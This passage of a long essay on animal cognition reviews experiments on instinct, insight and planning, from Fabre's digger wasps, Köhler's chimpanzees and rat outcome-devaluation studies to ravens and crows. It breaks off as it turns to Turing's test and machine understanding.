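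People who gain their sight late often see badly, so testing them can't settle the question. Chicks, however, can stay in the dark for a day without harm, and they become attached to whatever they spend their first hours with, a form of learning called imprinting. Versace and colleagues hatched chicks in complete darkness, each in a box with two wooden cubes. In some boxes the cubes were smooth, and in others twelve steel bolts stuck out of the sides of each cube. After at least 24 hours the chicks saw light for the first time, in an arena with a smooth cube in one corner and a bumpy one in another, both turning slowly behind a mesh. A box with bolts in it stood behind the smooth cube, so that bolts were visible in both corners.

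Chicks raised with smooth cubes spent 61 per cent of their choosing time near the smooth one, while those raised with bumpy cubes spent 45 per cent of theirs near the smooth one. The difference appeared within the first minute. Infrared film of other chicks showed that they spent more than half their time in the dark touching the cubes, so they had plenty of opportunity to learn how a cube feels.

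The effect is modest. The analysis leaves out 31 of the 103 chicks because they never went near either cube. The chicks raised with bumps preferred the bumpy cube only 55 to 45, which by itself is hard to tell from no preference, so the result depends on the contrast between the groups. Since both objects were cubes, the chicks matched a texture, whereas Molyneux had asked about a shape. They might have done it by a general likeness between a surface that feels busy and one that looks busy.

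Even so, this result is harder to reconcile with Whewell's account than anything in Spalding. The chick learned what its cube was like by leaning on it in the dark, and used what it had learned to decide where to walk in the light. It apparently did not have to learn how a felt surface corresponds to a seen one. Whewell thought the ideas in instinct exist only so far as particular actions are concerned, but here an idea seems to have carried over from touch to sight and from leaning to walking.

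Other parts of a chick's vision depend on what it has seen. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* (2024) reports experiments in which each chick grew up with a single virtual object on a screen, while a computer recorded its behaviour for up to two weeks. The chicks recognised objects with surface features but failed with line drawings of the same objects. Researchers therefore have to determine separately for each instinctive ability whether it needs practice.

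### The wasp that went in forty times

The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre interrupted the routine of a digger wasp, *Sphex*, which stocks her burrow with crickets she has paralysed with her sting. The wasp leaves the cricket on the threshold, goes inside for a moment, then comes out and drags it in. While one wasp was inside, Fabre moved her cricket a few inches away. She brought it back to the threshold and went inside again without it, so he moved it again. He reported in 1879 that he did this forty times, and that "her persistence vanquished mine and her tactics never varied".

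Most people know the story from a 1963 popular book on the brain by the engineer Dean Wooldridge. Dennett used it for thirty years, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, went back to the sources and found that Fabre had reported mixed results. In the first colony, every wasp he tried kept repeating the routine. In a second colony, some distance away, the wasp went through two or three rounds, then took the cricket by its antennae and pulled it straight in. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner and some later. The next day, in another place, he found wasps that repeated the routine every time.

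Fabre treated the cleverer wasps as exceptions without giving a reason, though doing so suited his belief that God had fixed the behaviour of each species. Wooldridge's likely source was *The Science of Life*, by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. Its paragraph on Fabre's wasp then describes an American wasp that did drag her prey straight in after a number of trials. Wooldridge left out both the American wasp and Fabre's name, which made the story hard to check.

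Keijzer also traced the later attempts to repeat the test.

| Experimenter | Wasp | Rounds before she changed |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879, first colony | *Sphex flavipennis* | none changed; one wasp went through forty |
| Fabre, 1879, second colony | *Sphex flavipennis* | a few |
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, 1900 | *Sphex ichneumonea*, one wasp on three days | four, four and seven |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila campestris* | up to twenty |
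| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | at most three or four |
| Brockmann, 1985 | *Sphex ichneumoneus*, 31 wasps | ten changed within fifteen; twelve did not |

Jane Brockmann's experiment is the most careful of these. She put the prey in fifteen places, two to eight centimetres from the entrance, in random order. The table excludes five wasps that gave up looking for the prey and four that failed to finish for other reasons.

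The aim of getting the cricket underground does not seem to control what the wasp does at the burrow entrance, at least not by itself. If it did, a wasp that had just found her burrow clear should have dragged the cricket in, but twelve of Brockmann's wasps went in to look fifteen times.

The visit may be more useful than it looks. Walter Teschner noticed that some wasps use it to turn round, so that they come out head first and can seize the prey. To skip the visit, these wasps would have to find a new way of turning. A parasite might also slip into the burrow while the wasp is away fetching the cricket, which would give her a reason to look inside again. Brockmann thought that the wasps kept putting the prey back in position because it easily gets stuck if they pull it in from the wrong angle.

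The test can't show that the wasp represents nothing. She finds that the cricket has gone, searches for it, and brings it back to the right spot. At most, she fails to use the fact that she has already checked the burrow. Similarly, a person who has made sure the stove is off may well check it again when she comes back into the house for her gloves.

Moving the cricket by hand is also an unnatural disturbance, though something similar happens when prey slides down sandy slopes. Teschner watched one wasp, number 91, carry a caterpillar up to her burrow on a steep slope and lose it six times while she turned round. The seventh time, she gripped it by the middle, dragged it above the hole, braked it with her legs as she turned, and got it in.

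### The goose that rolled no egg

In 1938 the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz and his Dutch colleague Nikolaas Tinbergen described a neater case in the greylag goose. When a sitting goose sees an egg outside the nest, she stretches out her neck, puts her bill beyond the egg and rolls it back towards her, moving her bill from side to side to keep the egg from slipping away. If the egg slips away anyway, or the experimenter takes it, she often goes on drawing her bill back to the nest with nothing under it, but the sideways movements stop. They also stop when she is rolling a cylinder, which moves in a straight line without steadying.

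So one action has two parts, controlled in different ways. The feel of the egg against the bill guides the sideways movements throughout, while the pull, once started, continues to the end even without the egg.

This fit Lorenz's theory of instinct, which he had adapted from the American psychologist Wallace Craig. Dhein's *In Defense of Instinct Concepts* explains that Craig divided instinctive behaviour into a restless search, which learning can improve, and a stereotyped final act, which brings the animal to rest. The animal need not know what the final act is for. Lorenz used the word "instinct" only for the final act, and later compared it to water building up in a tank until a suitable stimulus opens the valve. In this model, the goose no longer needs the egg once the act has begun.

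The empty pull shows that the goose isn't checking, moment by moment, whether the egg is coming nearer. She may still have had information about the egg when she began, since she had to put her bill in the right place. A person who lifts an empty milk carton too hard, believing it full, also doesn't adjust to the facts until the movement is over, and the mistake comes from that belief. The goose's pull might depend on a similar out-of-date state, or it might simply continue once started, and we can't tell which by watching her finish it.

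Even a stereotyped sequence can include something like an idea as one of its links. In *What Is An Instinct?*, William James quotes the German author Schneider, who broke down the hamster's storing of corn into three impulses. The sight of food makes it fill its cheeks, full cheeks make it hurry home, and the sight of the storehouse makes it empty them. The hamster needs no plan of the whole. But it can't see its home when it sets off, and Schneider attributes the second impulse to "the idea of" the dwelling-place.

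Biologists have since found a similar arrangement in a poison frog. According to *Induced parental care in a poison frog*, tadpoles on a frog's back set off a fixed series of actions: the frog orients itself, travels quickly to a pool, inspects it, drops the tadpoles and goes home. The trigger is simple, but the frog finds its way using long-term memory of where things are.

### What a digger wasp keeps track of

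Gerard Baerends, a student of Tinbergen's, found the best evidence against the popular picture of *Sphex* in a related wasp, *Ammophila*. The female looks after several burrows at once, each with a single larva. At intervals she visits a burrow without bringing food, then fetches caterpillars for it. Baerends replaced the burrows with plaster nests that he could open, and added or removed caterpillars and larvae. If he did this before her visit, she adjusted the number of caterpillars she brought, and the visit could affect her hunting into the next day. If he did it after the visit, she kept supplying the nest according to what she had found there.

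One could call this behaviour rigid, since the wasp ignores changes in front of her each time she delivers a caterpillar. It is also the clearest sign of a representation in any of these experiments. The morning visit leaves her in a state that represents what the nest needs and directs her hunting that afternoon, and this state is wrong if somebody has changed the nest in the meantime.

Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, offered paralysed caterpillars to *Ammophila pubescens* at the mouth of the burrow, before and after the wasps inspected it. Before the inspection, 22 of 25 wasps refused the caterpillar. Afterwards, often less than a minute later, 21 of 25 took it. The wasps were therefore responding to more than the caterpillar alone.

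Jeremy Field and two colleagues studied the same species on a Surrey heath for *Memory and the scheduling of parental care in an insect population in the wild* (2025). In the abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Wasp Mothers Juggle Nests with Memory That Rivals Human Scheduling*, they report that a female can remember the positions of up to nine nests and feed her young in order of age, without first inspecting them all again. The average, as Oi and colleagues cite it, is just under five. Cosmos' *You probably don't want to know this* adds that mothers went to the eldest in 81 per cent of cases, whereas a wasp choosing at random among four hungry larvae would do so in 25 per cent. If a larva had died, the mother laid a new egg there and moved that nest to the end of her feeding order. Only 1.5 per cent of 1,293 deliveries went to another female's nest, though hundreds of burrows lay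 mixed together in bare sand. The wasps found their nests just as easily after the researchers swapped the plugs that close the burrows, so they weren't relying on the look or smell of the plugs.

The University of Exeter quoted Field as saying that the wasps also remember what they fed their young, but the claim in his abstract is more cautious. When the researchers swapped the first caterpillar for a larger one, the mother waited longer before bringing more food, but she decided this by looking into the nest again. She relied on memory when opening the nest would have exposed the larva to parasites, and looked inside when it was safer.

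A wasp may not need a sense of dates to feed her young in order of age. If her memory of each nest fades with time, always going to the nest she remembers most faintly would usually lead her to the eldest. Her mistakes are consistent with a limited memory of this kind, since she made more of them when she had more young or when a death had changed the order. Still, even a faded memory is about a particular nest and guides her when that nest is out of sight, whereas the lamb may need only the ground under its feet to walk.

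In Whewell's terms, the wasp has practical possession of some relations of place and order, including relations among things that are not present. Nobody has shown that she can use them for anything except looking after larvae.

### Is instinct one thing?

Darwin refused to define instinct. But in a passage Gordillo-García quotes, he says people usually call an action instinctive if an animal performs it without experience, if many individuals perform it in the same way, and if they don't know what it is for. Later writers often added that the animal can't vary the action.

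These properties do not have to go together. Chicks can aim a peck without being taught, but Rossi's chicks could also correct their aim. A digger wasp provisions her nest without being taught, but how she does it depends on what she finds. Learned behaviour can also be inflexible and unthinking, as when a man who has moved house drives to his old address after work.

In 1953 the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman used the point against Lorenz. Dhein separates two of Lehrman's arguments. The first is that calling a behaviour "instinctive" stops questions about how it develops, as if it could grow without any contribution from the environment. One of his examples was pecking. Zing-Yang Kuo had watched chick embryos through openings in the shell and seen the heartbeat push the head up and down, days before the embryo began to nod, open its bill and swallow. Spalding's hoods kept out light,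 but they could not remove the effects of what had already happened in the egg. It is unclear whether being moved by a heartbeat counts as practice, and it could hardly have taught the chick how far away a fly was.

Lehrman's second argument is that the word "instinctive" encourages bad inferences. A scientist finds that a behaviour develops reliably in every member of a species, calls it instinctive, and concludes that it must also work like Lorenz's tank. Other critics have since made the same complaint, listing more properties that people infer from the word.

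Dhein answers that the first argument only affects research on development. A researcher studying what sets off a behaviour in an adult animal can use the concept without any view about how the animal grew up. Dhein's reply to the second argument is that scientists can treat the inference as a guess to be tested, rather than as a proof.

The example is a 2018 study of desert ants by Wolf and colleagues. An ant that has been searching for food can walk straight home because it keeps track of its distance and direction from the nest. It measures distance by its strides and by how fast the ground appears to move past its eyes. Wolf and colleagues made the two measures conflict, and the ants often walked a distance between the two. To explain this, the researchers proposed a model descended from Lorenz's tank, with two stores that fill on the way out and drain on the way home. When a store is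 empty, the ant starts to search for the nest. Dhein thinks older ideas about instinct would suggest four of the model's five hypotheses. But the ant's experience of that day's walk fills the stores, so the same short journey is both learned and, in Dhein's sense, instinctive.

This is a reasonable defence of the concept as a source of hypotheses, provided that somebody tests them. The philosophers who retold the *Sphex* story inferred from an unlearned routine that the animal didn't think, and for decades hardly any of them looked up the wasps that had changed their routine. The defence also doesn't help Whewell much, because he needs more than a plausible hypothesis. His lamb walks without lessons, and perhaps it would keep making walking movements if someone lifted it off the ground. It might still be able to think about slopes, but to find out, an experimenter would have to give it a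 task that involved a slope and required something other than walking on it.

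## What would show that an animal grasps the relations it acts on?

Psychologists have looked for understanding in animals mostly by setting them problems that instinct does not solve, such as opening a latch or getting a banana that hangs out of reach. Natural selection can hardly have prepared an animal for these tasks in detail, but an animal that succeeds may have hit on the answer by luck and repeated what worked, without grasping how the latch holds the door. Most of the experiments are designed to distinguish this kind of learning from understanding.

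### Morgan's canon

The biologist George Romanes, a protégé of Darwin, thought that many animals reason. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich, in *Building a science of animal minds*, quote his definition of reason, which includes "conscious knowledge of the relation between means employed and ends attained". This is close to what Whewell called insight. Much of Romanes's evidence came from letters. Several correspondents described cats that opened doors by jumping up, hanging from the handle, pressing the thumb latch with one paw and pushing off the doorpost with their hind legs. He concluded that these cats knew how a door works and had reasoned that if a hand can press a latch, a paw can too.

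Morgan distrusted stories that begin when the animal is already skilled. His fox terrier, Tony, could open the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head, and Morgan had watched him learn this. Tony used to push his head between the railings to look at the road, and one day he happened to do it under the latch and lifted it. He then took about three weeks to learn to go straight to the right place. A visitor who saw only the finished skill might well have thought that Tony understood latches.

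In 1894 Morgan proposed that nobody should explain an action by a higher mental faculty if they can explain it by one "which stands lower in the psychological scale", a rule now known as Morgan's canon. Psychologists still argue about what makes a faculty lower. Many take it to mean simpler, but there is more than one way to measure simplicity. An explanation in which a chimpanzee does not reason about causes may involve the fewest mental processes, though it may require more evolutionary changes than one in which it does, because human beings reason about causes and are close relatives of chimpanzees. Morgan himself warned that a simple explanation is not necessarily true.

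Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, think Morgan's reasoning was better than philosophers have usually thought. He assumed that any animal with a higher faculty also has the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If the lower faculty is enough to produce some behaviour, the higher one would have added nothing there, so the behaviour gives no reason to think the higher one evolved. The argument is weak because a faculty can evolve for one purpose and then be used for others, just as someone who has learned long division may use it on a sum she could have done on her fingers.

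According to the entry *Morgan's Canon*, Morgan saw that readers had misunderstood his rule. In 1903 he added that it does not exclude a higher explanation of a particular act if there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty. The canon therefore limits what can be claimed on a given body of evidence. It gives no reason to believe that the animal lacks the faculty, although Morgan held in *Animal Life and Intelligence* that the rational faculty has developed "in man alone".

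### Cats in boxes

In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden crates, with food outside, to watch them learn from the beginning. A cat could open the door by a simple act, such as clawing a wire loop, and Thorndike timed how long it took. A young cat would squeeze at every gap and bite and claw whatever it could reach until it caught the loop by accident. Thorndike then fed it and put it back in the crate.

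One cat needed 160 seconds to get out of the box with a loop at the front the first time, 30 the second and 90 the third. On its tenth trial it took 11 seconds, on its twelfth 20, and on its twenty-fourth and last 7. Thorndike argued that if the cat had at some point seen how the loop worked, its times would have dropped suddenly and stayed low. They came down unevenly over two dozen trials instead, as they would if each success slightly strengthened the habit of clawing there. (He admitted that a sudden drop would not prove much either if the act was an easy one, because a single success might be enough to fix it.)

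Thorndike also built a box with a thumb latch, to test the kind of story that had impressed Romanes. All eight cats he tried pressed the latch while struggling, five got out, and three eventually attacked the latch as soon as he put them in. Another cat escaped in eleven of its first twelve trials, then failed three times in a row. Thorndike thought these failures proved that the cat had never worked out what to do, since if it had, it should have been able to do so again.

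These results refute Romanes's inference, because they show that a cat can learn to open a latched door without reasoning about it. They are weaker evidence that cats can't reason. In some of the boxes, the string ran outside and came in through a hole at the back, so the cat could not see what the loop was attached to. In one box, Thorndike let the cat out whenever it licked itself. Cats learned this too, and with practice the lick shrank to a quick turn of the head. Even an animal that understood mechanics would have had to find that solution by accident, because no mechanism connected licking to the door.

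### Köhler's chimpanzees

The German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler wanted problems in which the animal could see everything relevant to the solution. From 1913 to 1917 he worked with nine chimpanzees at a research station on Tenerife. Köhler (1925) explains in *The Mentality of Apes* that in all his experiments he blocked the direct way to some fruit and left a roundabout way open.

In an early trial, Köhler hung a basket of fruit about two metres up on a string. The string ran through a ring in the wire roof and ended in a loop over the stump of a branch three metres away. A male chimpanzee called Sultan looked at the basket, stamped on a wall for a while and tried to reach his companions. Then he suddenly climbed the tree to the loop and pulled the string, watching the basket. It bumped against the roof and tipped out a banana. Later he pulled so hard that the string broke. He never slipped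 the loop off the branch to let the basket fall, which would have been easiest. Köhler thought that Sultan had grasped the connection between string and basket, but could not tell whether Sultan had noticed how the loop was fixed.

Köhler's criterion of insight is that the animal produces "a complete solution with reference to the whole lay-out of the field". If a chimpanzee instead solved a problem by making five movements that happened to come in the right order, the first movement would have no more to do with the second than with any other movement it might have made next. Köhler compares such a sequence to winning numbers at roulette. He usually saw the animal solve the problem in one smooth action, often after a period of perplexity or quiet. He showed Sultan, one of his chimpanzees, to a colleague who believed that such solutions came about by chance. The visitor was most impressed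 when Sultan, after three attempts at a problem, stopped, slowly scratched his head and looked over the whole scene, moving only his head and eyes.

A pause can be interpreted in many ways, though, and Köhler had better evidence from how the same chimpanzees stacked boxes. They had a clear enough idea of putting a second box on the first, but they did not know how to make the pile stand, so they moved the boxes around until it happened to hold. Köhler therefore knew what success by chance looked like in a chimpanzee, and could say that the other solutions looked different.

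Köhler's idea of insight overlaps with Whewell's, since in both the agent takes in how things are related and acts because of those relations. Köhler even required some awareness of dependence. In a passage quoted in *The irreconcilability of insight*, he says that a person would experience a scene without insight if, of its parts, "none was felt directly to depend upon any other". The shared word is weak evidence of any link between the two men, because Köhler and his translator, Ella Winter, agreed on "insight" as a translation of the German *Einsicht*.

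But Whewell also required that the agent be able to think about the relation when it has no task to perform, and Köhler's criterion does not test for this. Sultan wanted a banana and had the string, the ring and the basket in front of him, so his behaviour does not show whether he could think about strings in general when he wasn't trying to get food. Köhler also looked for one smooth, continuous action, whereas insight in Whewell's sense can be slow, as when a surveyor spends a month working out the height of a mountain.

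### What the animal already knew

Köhler knew little about what most of his chimpanzees had done before they came to Tenerife. In 1945 the American psychologist Herbert Birch tested six young chimpanzees whose histories he knew. He put food outside the cage and a stick within reach, so that they could rake the food in. Only two succeeded. One was the only chimpanzee that regularly played with sticks, and the other seems to have started by accidentally knocking the stick against the food. Birch then left sticks in their enclosure for three days, and the chimpanzees poked things with them. When he repeated the test, all six raked in the food within 20 seconds, according to the review *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use*.

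This is a large effect for three days of play, but it does not show that the solution was only habit. According to Birch, nobody had rewarded the animals for raking, and he described their success as combining old activities into a new pattern. Köhler could have accepted that description. He reports that Sultan was playing when he discovered how to fit one bamboo rod into another, and argues that the important part is Sultan's intelligent use of the double stick afterwards. Birch's experiment shows that a sudden solution can depend on experience the observer never saw. Because he retested the same animals, their earlier failures may also have helped.

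Köhler hung a banana out of reach and left a box some way off. One of his chimpanzees paced about, then suddenly pushed the box nearly underneath the banana and jumped from it. In *'Insight' in the pigeon*, Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984) tried to supply all the experience needed to solve a similar problem themselves. Pigeons do not normally push boxes or climb on them to reach things. The researchers trained eleven birds in different combinations of skills. In the full training, a pigeon learned to push a small box towards a green spot on the wall and, in separate sessions, to climb on a fixed box and peck a toy banana overhead. The researchers also left it alone with the banana out of reach until it stopped trying to fly or jump to it. They never rewarded it for pushing the box with the banana present.

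| Training before the test | Birds | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Push towards a spot, climb and peck, give up jumping | 4 | All solved it; one took 24 minutes, under bright film lights |
| The same, but without giving up jumping | 1 | Solved it after about 7 minutes |
| Push aimlessly, climb and peck | 2 | Pushed the box all over; one solved it after more than 14 minutes |
| Climb and peck, never push | 2 | Never pushed the box |
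| Peck the banana, never climb | 2 | Stretched towards it, then gave up |

The first three pigeons looked "confused", turning from the banana to the box and back, and then suddenly began to push the box. They watched the banana as they pushed, corrected the box's direction, stopped under the banana, climbed up and pecked. Epstein and colleagues point out that this meets Köhler's criterion, but they explain it without insight. On their account, when the pigeon gives up on the banana it turns to the box, and the sight of the box triggers pushing. Once the box is under the banana, the bird sees the scene in which it learned to climb, so it climbs. *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon* (Epstein, 1987) describes a later experiment in which the bird first had to open a door, and it combined all four skills.

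This explanation is missing a step. The birds had learned to push the box towards a green spot, and Epstein and colleagues say it is unclear why they pushed it towards a banana. If a pigeon can treat the banana as a place to take the box because it wants to get up there, it has much of what Köhler meant by insight.

Cook and Fowler (2013), in *'Insight' in pigeons*, tested whether pigeons push a box in order to stand on it. They first replicated the original result with two birds, which took 128 and 166 seconds. They then trained pigeons to push two blue boxes equally often. One had a flat top, and the other had a funnel and metal bumps sticking out of it, so a bird couldn't stand on it. A pigeon that pushes a box to stand on it should choose the flat one. One pigeon pushed both boxes around in two tests of about ten minutes and never solved the problem. A second eventually reached the banana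 in all three of its tests, but in one of them it moved the useless box 302 centimetres and the useful one 183. With only the flat box available, the same bird needed 24 seconds to reach the banana.

Later training showed that the second pigeon could tell the boxes apart by sight. It had practised standing on a different box, so it may not have known that the bumps would stop it from standing. Even so, the directness that had looked like insight disappeared when the choice depended on what the box was for.

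Two mammals have done better, though each is a single case. In *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant* (2011), Foerder, Galloway and colleagues hung food out of reach of three elephants. One, a seven-year-old male, moved a large plastic cube into place and stood on it, without any trial and error that the researchers observed. He later fetched the cube from other places to reach other things. In January 2026 the biologists Antonio Osuna-Mascaró and Alice Auersperg described an Austrian cow, Veronika, that scratches herself with a long-handled brush. She mostly uses the bristles on her back and turns the brush round to use the smooth end on her belly, where the skin is softer. Unlike Cook and Fowler's pigeons, which failed to choose the right box, she chose the right end of the brush, but she had been scratching herself with sticks for years and may have learned this through practice.

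### Food on a string

Some birds can pull up a piece of meat that hangs from their perch on a string, often at the first attempt. The bird reaches down, pulls up a length of string, holds it under one foot and reaches down again. It must repeat this several times before it can eat, so it seems to foresee the result of pulling. Alternatively, seeing the meat come closer with each pull may reward the bird for pulling.

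Alex Taylor and colleagues tested the alternative in 2010 with New Caledonian crows, which make tools in the wild. They ran the string through a hole in a board, so a crow could hardly see the meat while pulling. Crows that already knew how to pull string made more mistakes than before. Crows that had never done it either failed or succeeded by trial and error. When Taylor and colleagues put a mirror beside the apparatus so that inexperienced crows could see the meat rise, two of these crows did as well as the experienced ones. In 2012 the same laboratory laid strings flat, arranged so that the first pulls did not bring the food closer. People solved this problem, but only one of the crows got the food.

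The samples are small, and covering the meat makes the task harder even for an animal that understands it. But a person who knows that the string is tied to the meat will keep pulling for a while without seeing the meat move, and most of these crows didn't. So a bird may solve a problem at once, in a series of well-ordered actions, and still be relying on what it sees after each pull.

In 2016, Sylvain Alem and colleagues gave bumblebees a string-pulling problem. They put artificial flowers with sugar water under a clear sheet, with a string attached to each. Two of 110 untrained bees worked out how to pull a flower out. When the experimenters trained bees in stages, starting with flowers only partly under the sheet, 23 of 40 learned. Another 15 of 25 learned after watching a trained bee from behind a screen. Untrained bees failed when the string was coiled, so that a tug did not move the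 flower. Alem and colleagues think the string-pulling can be explained by trial and error and simple associative learning, which strengthens or weakens links between stimuli, responses and rewards.

### Does the rat know what the lever brings?

In all these experiments it is hard to tell what the animal expects to happen. A procedure called *outcome devaluation* tests this directly by changing the value of a reward after the animal has learned to get it. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the classic version in 1981.

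A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then remove the lever, let the rat eat the same pellets, and inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After a few such meals, the rat refuses the pellets. Finally, the experimenters bring back the lever, which now delivers nothing, and count how often the rat presses it.

Each part of the procedure rules out a simpler explanation. Illness has never followed a press, so the rat can't have learned that pressing makes it sick. The lever delivers no food during the test, so the rat can't learn then that pressing brings food it now finds disgusting. Other rats get the same injections after eating a different food, to check whether the illness simply makes rats sluggish. If the rat presses less than these rats from the start of the test, it must be combining two things it learned separately: that pressing brings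 pellets, and that pellets are bad.

Suppose the rat also has a chain that delivers sugar water when pulled, and that a pellet is worth 10 to the rat and the sugar water 6. The rat might control its behaviour by keeping a *stored value* for each act, a running record of how rewarding that act has been. Or it might use *model-based control*, representing what each act leads to and working out the act's value from what that outcome is worth now.

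| | Press lever | Pull chain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the illness, either way | 10 | 6 | Lever |
| After the illness, stored value | 10 | 6 | Lever |
| After the illness, model-based | 0 | 6 | Chain |

The illness makes the pellet worthless, but the stored value of pressing stays at 10 until the rat presses the lever again and gets nothing. If each unrewarded press lowers that value by a tenth, it falls to 9, 8.1, 7.3, 6.6 and 5.9, so the rat presses five times before the chain looks better. A rat that uses a model multiplies the chance of a pellet (1) by the pellet's new value (0) and goes to the chain on its first choice.

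Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed less when the illness had followed the food they had worked for. In 1985 Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla gave rats a lever and a chain that earned different foods, and the rats cut back on whichever act had earned the spoiled food. But the lever might have disgusted the rats simply by reminding them of the pellets. Dickinson and colleagues later had rats push a single pole to the left for one food and to the right for another, and the rats pushed less in the direction that had earned the spoiled food. Disgust at the sight of the pole can't explain the difference, because the rats pushed the same pole in both directions.

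In 1991 Bernard Balleine and Dickinson made rats ill once, straight after they had worked for food. The rats kept pressing the lever for that food until they had tasted it again and found it unpleasant. It seems a rat can be ready to dislike a food before it has the information it needs to stop working for it.

Practice can also remove the effect of devaluing a reward. Adams reported in 1982 that after he paired food pellets with illness, rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less, while rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats whose food he had not spoiled. Psychologists usually say that the act has become a habit. Köhler had noticed something similar in Tenerife. After a chimpanzee had used a swinging door about twenty times to reach fruit, it began to use the door in problems where it was no help. He called such mistakes the after-effects of former genuine solutions.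 Long training does not always produce habits, however. Rats trained to perform two acts for two different rewards often stay sensitive to devaluation, and in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits in people by training them for longer.

Both kinds of rat press the lever in the same way while pellets are worth eating. The devaluation test separates them, and it also gives a clear sense in which the rat with less training grasps a relation. Something in that rat represents the fact that pressing brings pellets, and the rat can combine that fact with information it learned separately. By contrast, the *Sphex* wasps that kept going back into a burrow they had just inspected failed to use what they had found out.

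### Do ravens plan?

The rat's model needs only a single step, from press to pellet. Planning for a need that will arise later, in another situation, seems to ask for more. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath, at Lund University in Sweden, reported experiments with five ravens. The birds learned to drop a stone into a box, which then released a piece of dog food. The experimenters took the box away and later offered each raven a tray holding the stone and several useless objects. Fifteen minutes after that they brought back the box. The ravens usually chose the stone, and they opened the box with it in 86 per cent of cases. In another version they had to keep a bottle cap to exchange for food, and succeeded in 78 per cent. They also did well when the wait was 17 hours, and when the tray held a small piece of food that they could have eaten at once. (One female had to sit out the stone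 test because she had found a way to work the box with bits of wood.)

The Swedish biologist Johan Lind answered in 2018 with a computer model that contains no plans. It learns how much an act is worth in the presence of an object, and also how much the object itself is worth. Each time one thing follows another, the value *w* of the earlier one changes according to the rule

*w* ← *w* + *α*(*u* + *w*′ − *w*),

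where *u* is any reward that comes next, *w*′ is the learned value of whatever comes next, and *α* sets the speed of learning. Suppose that a large piece of food is worth 10 and *α* is 0.2. A stone that starts at 0 and always leads to food rises to 2, then 3.6, then 4.9, and eventually gets close to 10. The useless objects stay near 0. Offered the tray, the model takes the stone, even if there is a snack worth 3 beside it, because the stone has become valuable in its own right. It need not represent the box that will come back in a quarter of an hour. In Lind's simulations the model reproduced the main pattern of the ravens' choices and also of an earlier experiment on apes.

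Lind concluded that nobody can rule out an associative explanation of these results, which is weaker than saying that the explanation is true. Osvath and Kabadayi had already rejected a similar objection from other critics. But in their experiments the useful object was also the one with the strongest history of reward, so a bird that planned and a bird that picked its favourite object would often have made the same choice.

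In two later experiments, the favourite objects had different uses. Katherine Dickerson and colleagues (2018) offered young children several objects, including two that had already brought them something good, but only one of those two was still useful. Children aged five and over chose the useful one more often than chance. Three- and four-year-olds didn't, although the four-year-olds remembered what had happened. In 2020 Markus Boeckle and colleagues showed New Caledonian crows one of two baited devices, let them choose among five objects five minutes later, and gave them access to the device ten minutes after that. The crows chose the tool that fitted the device they had seen and ignored a tool that had worked on the other device.

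A single stored value for each tool can't explain the crows' choice, because the better tool changed with the device. A link from each device to its tool, together with a memory of which device the crow had seen, could explain it. That is still more than Lind's model needs for the ravens, because the crow has to use this memory to choose a tool when the device is out of sight. In a similar way, a digger wasp's morning visit to a burrow directs her hunting in the afternoon. Nobody knows whether the crow also pictures itself using the tool later.

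### Weighing the evidence

In October 2025 Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues reported in *Science* on a different relation, between a clue and what it indicates. They hid food in one of two boxes and gave chimpanzees evidence of where it was. For example, seeing the food through a window was strong evidence, and hearing a rattle when the box was shaken was weaker evidence. The chimpanzee chose a box, then got evidence for the other one and could choose again. Chimpanzees tended to switch when the new evidence was stronger and to stay with their first box when it was weaker. In further tests the experimenters undermined an earlier clue, for example by showing that a stone had made the rattle, and the chimpanzees then gave that clue less weight.

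A fixed link between rattling and food would explain why a chimpanzee goes to a box that rattles, but it doesn't so easily explain why the chimpanzee would discount an earlier rattle after seeing the stone. The case resembles outcome devaluation, except that a piece of evidence loses its value instead of a reward. Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees evaluate their evidence reflectively. A more cautious reading is that seeing the stone changes what the chimpanzee believes is in the box, and that it chooses again on that basis without thinking about evidence as such.

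On either reading, Whewell's claim that ideas exist in animals only so far as particular actions are concerned looks too strong. A rat that stops pressing a lever when its food has gone bad, or a chimpanzee that corrects its guess, can combine pieces of knowledge that it gained in different ways. This flexibility is good evidence that the animal has a representation, and that it can use a relation in practice beyond a single routine. Whewell might reply that he wasn't talking about cases like lever pressing, which is not an instinct. The flexibility also doesn't show that the animal can contemplate the relation. The chimpanzee compares clues to get food, and every experiment here ends with something that the animal wants.

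An animal might think about a relation with no practical aim and never show it in its behaviour. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich recount that Morgan, writing in 1886, still doubted that a science of animal minds was possible. He thought that we guess at all other minds by analogy with our own, but that the difficulty is smaller with people because we can at least check our guesses by talking to them.

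## Can behaviour alone show whether there is understanding?

In 1950 the English mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. If only something that understands could pass, a long enough conversation would settle whether a machine understands, and nobody would need to look inside it. In the animal experiments, changing the task often exposed a creature that relied on a simpler trick. One of Cook and Fowler's pigeons, for example, pushed a box it couldn't stand on. The American philosophers Ned Block and John Searle each described a system that no test of its behaviour would expose, but that they argued would still understand nothing.

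### A machine that looks up its answers

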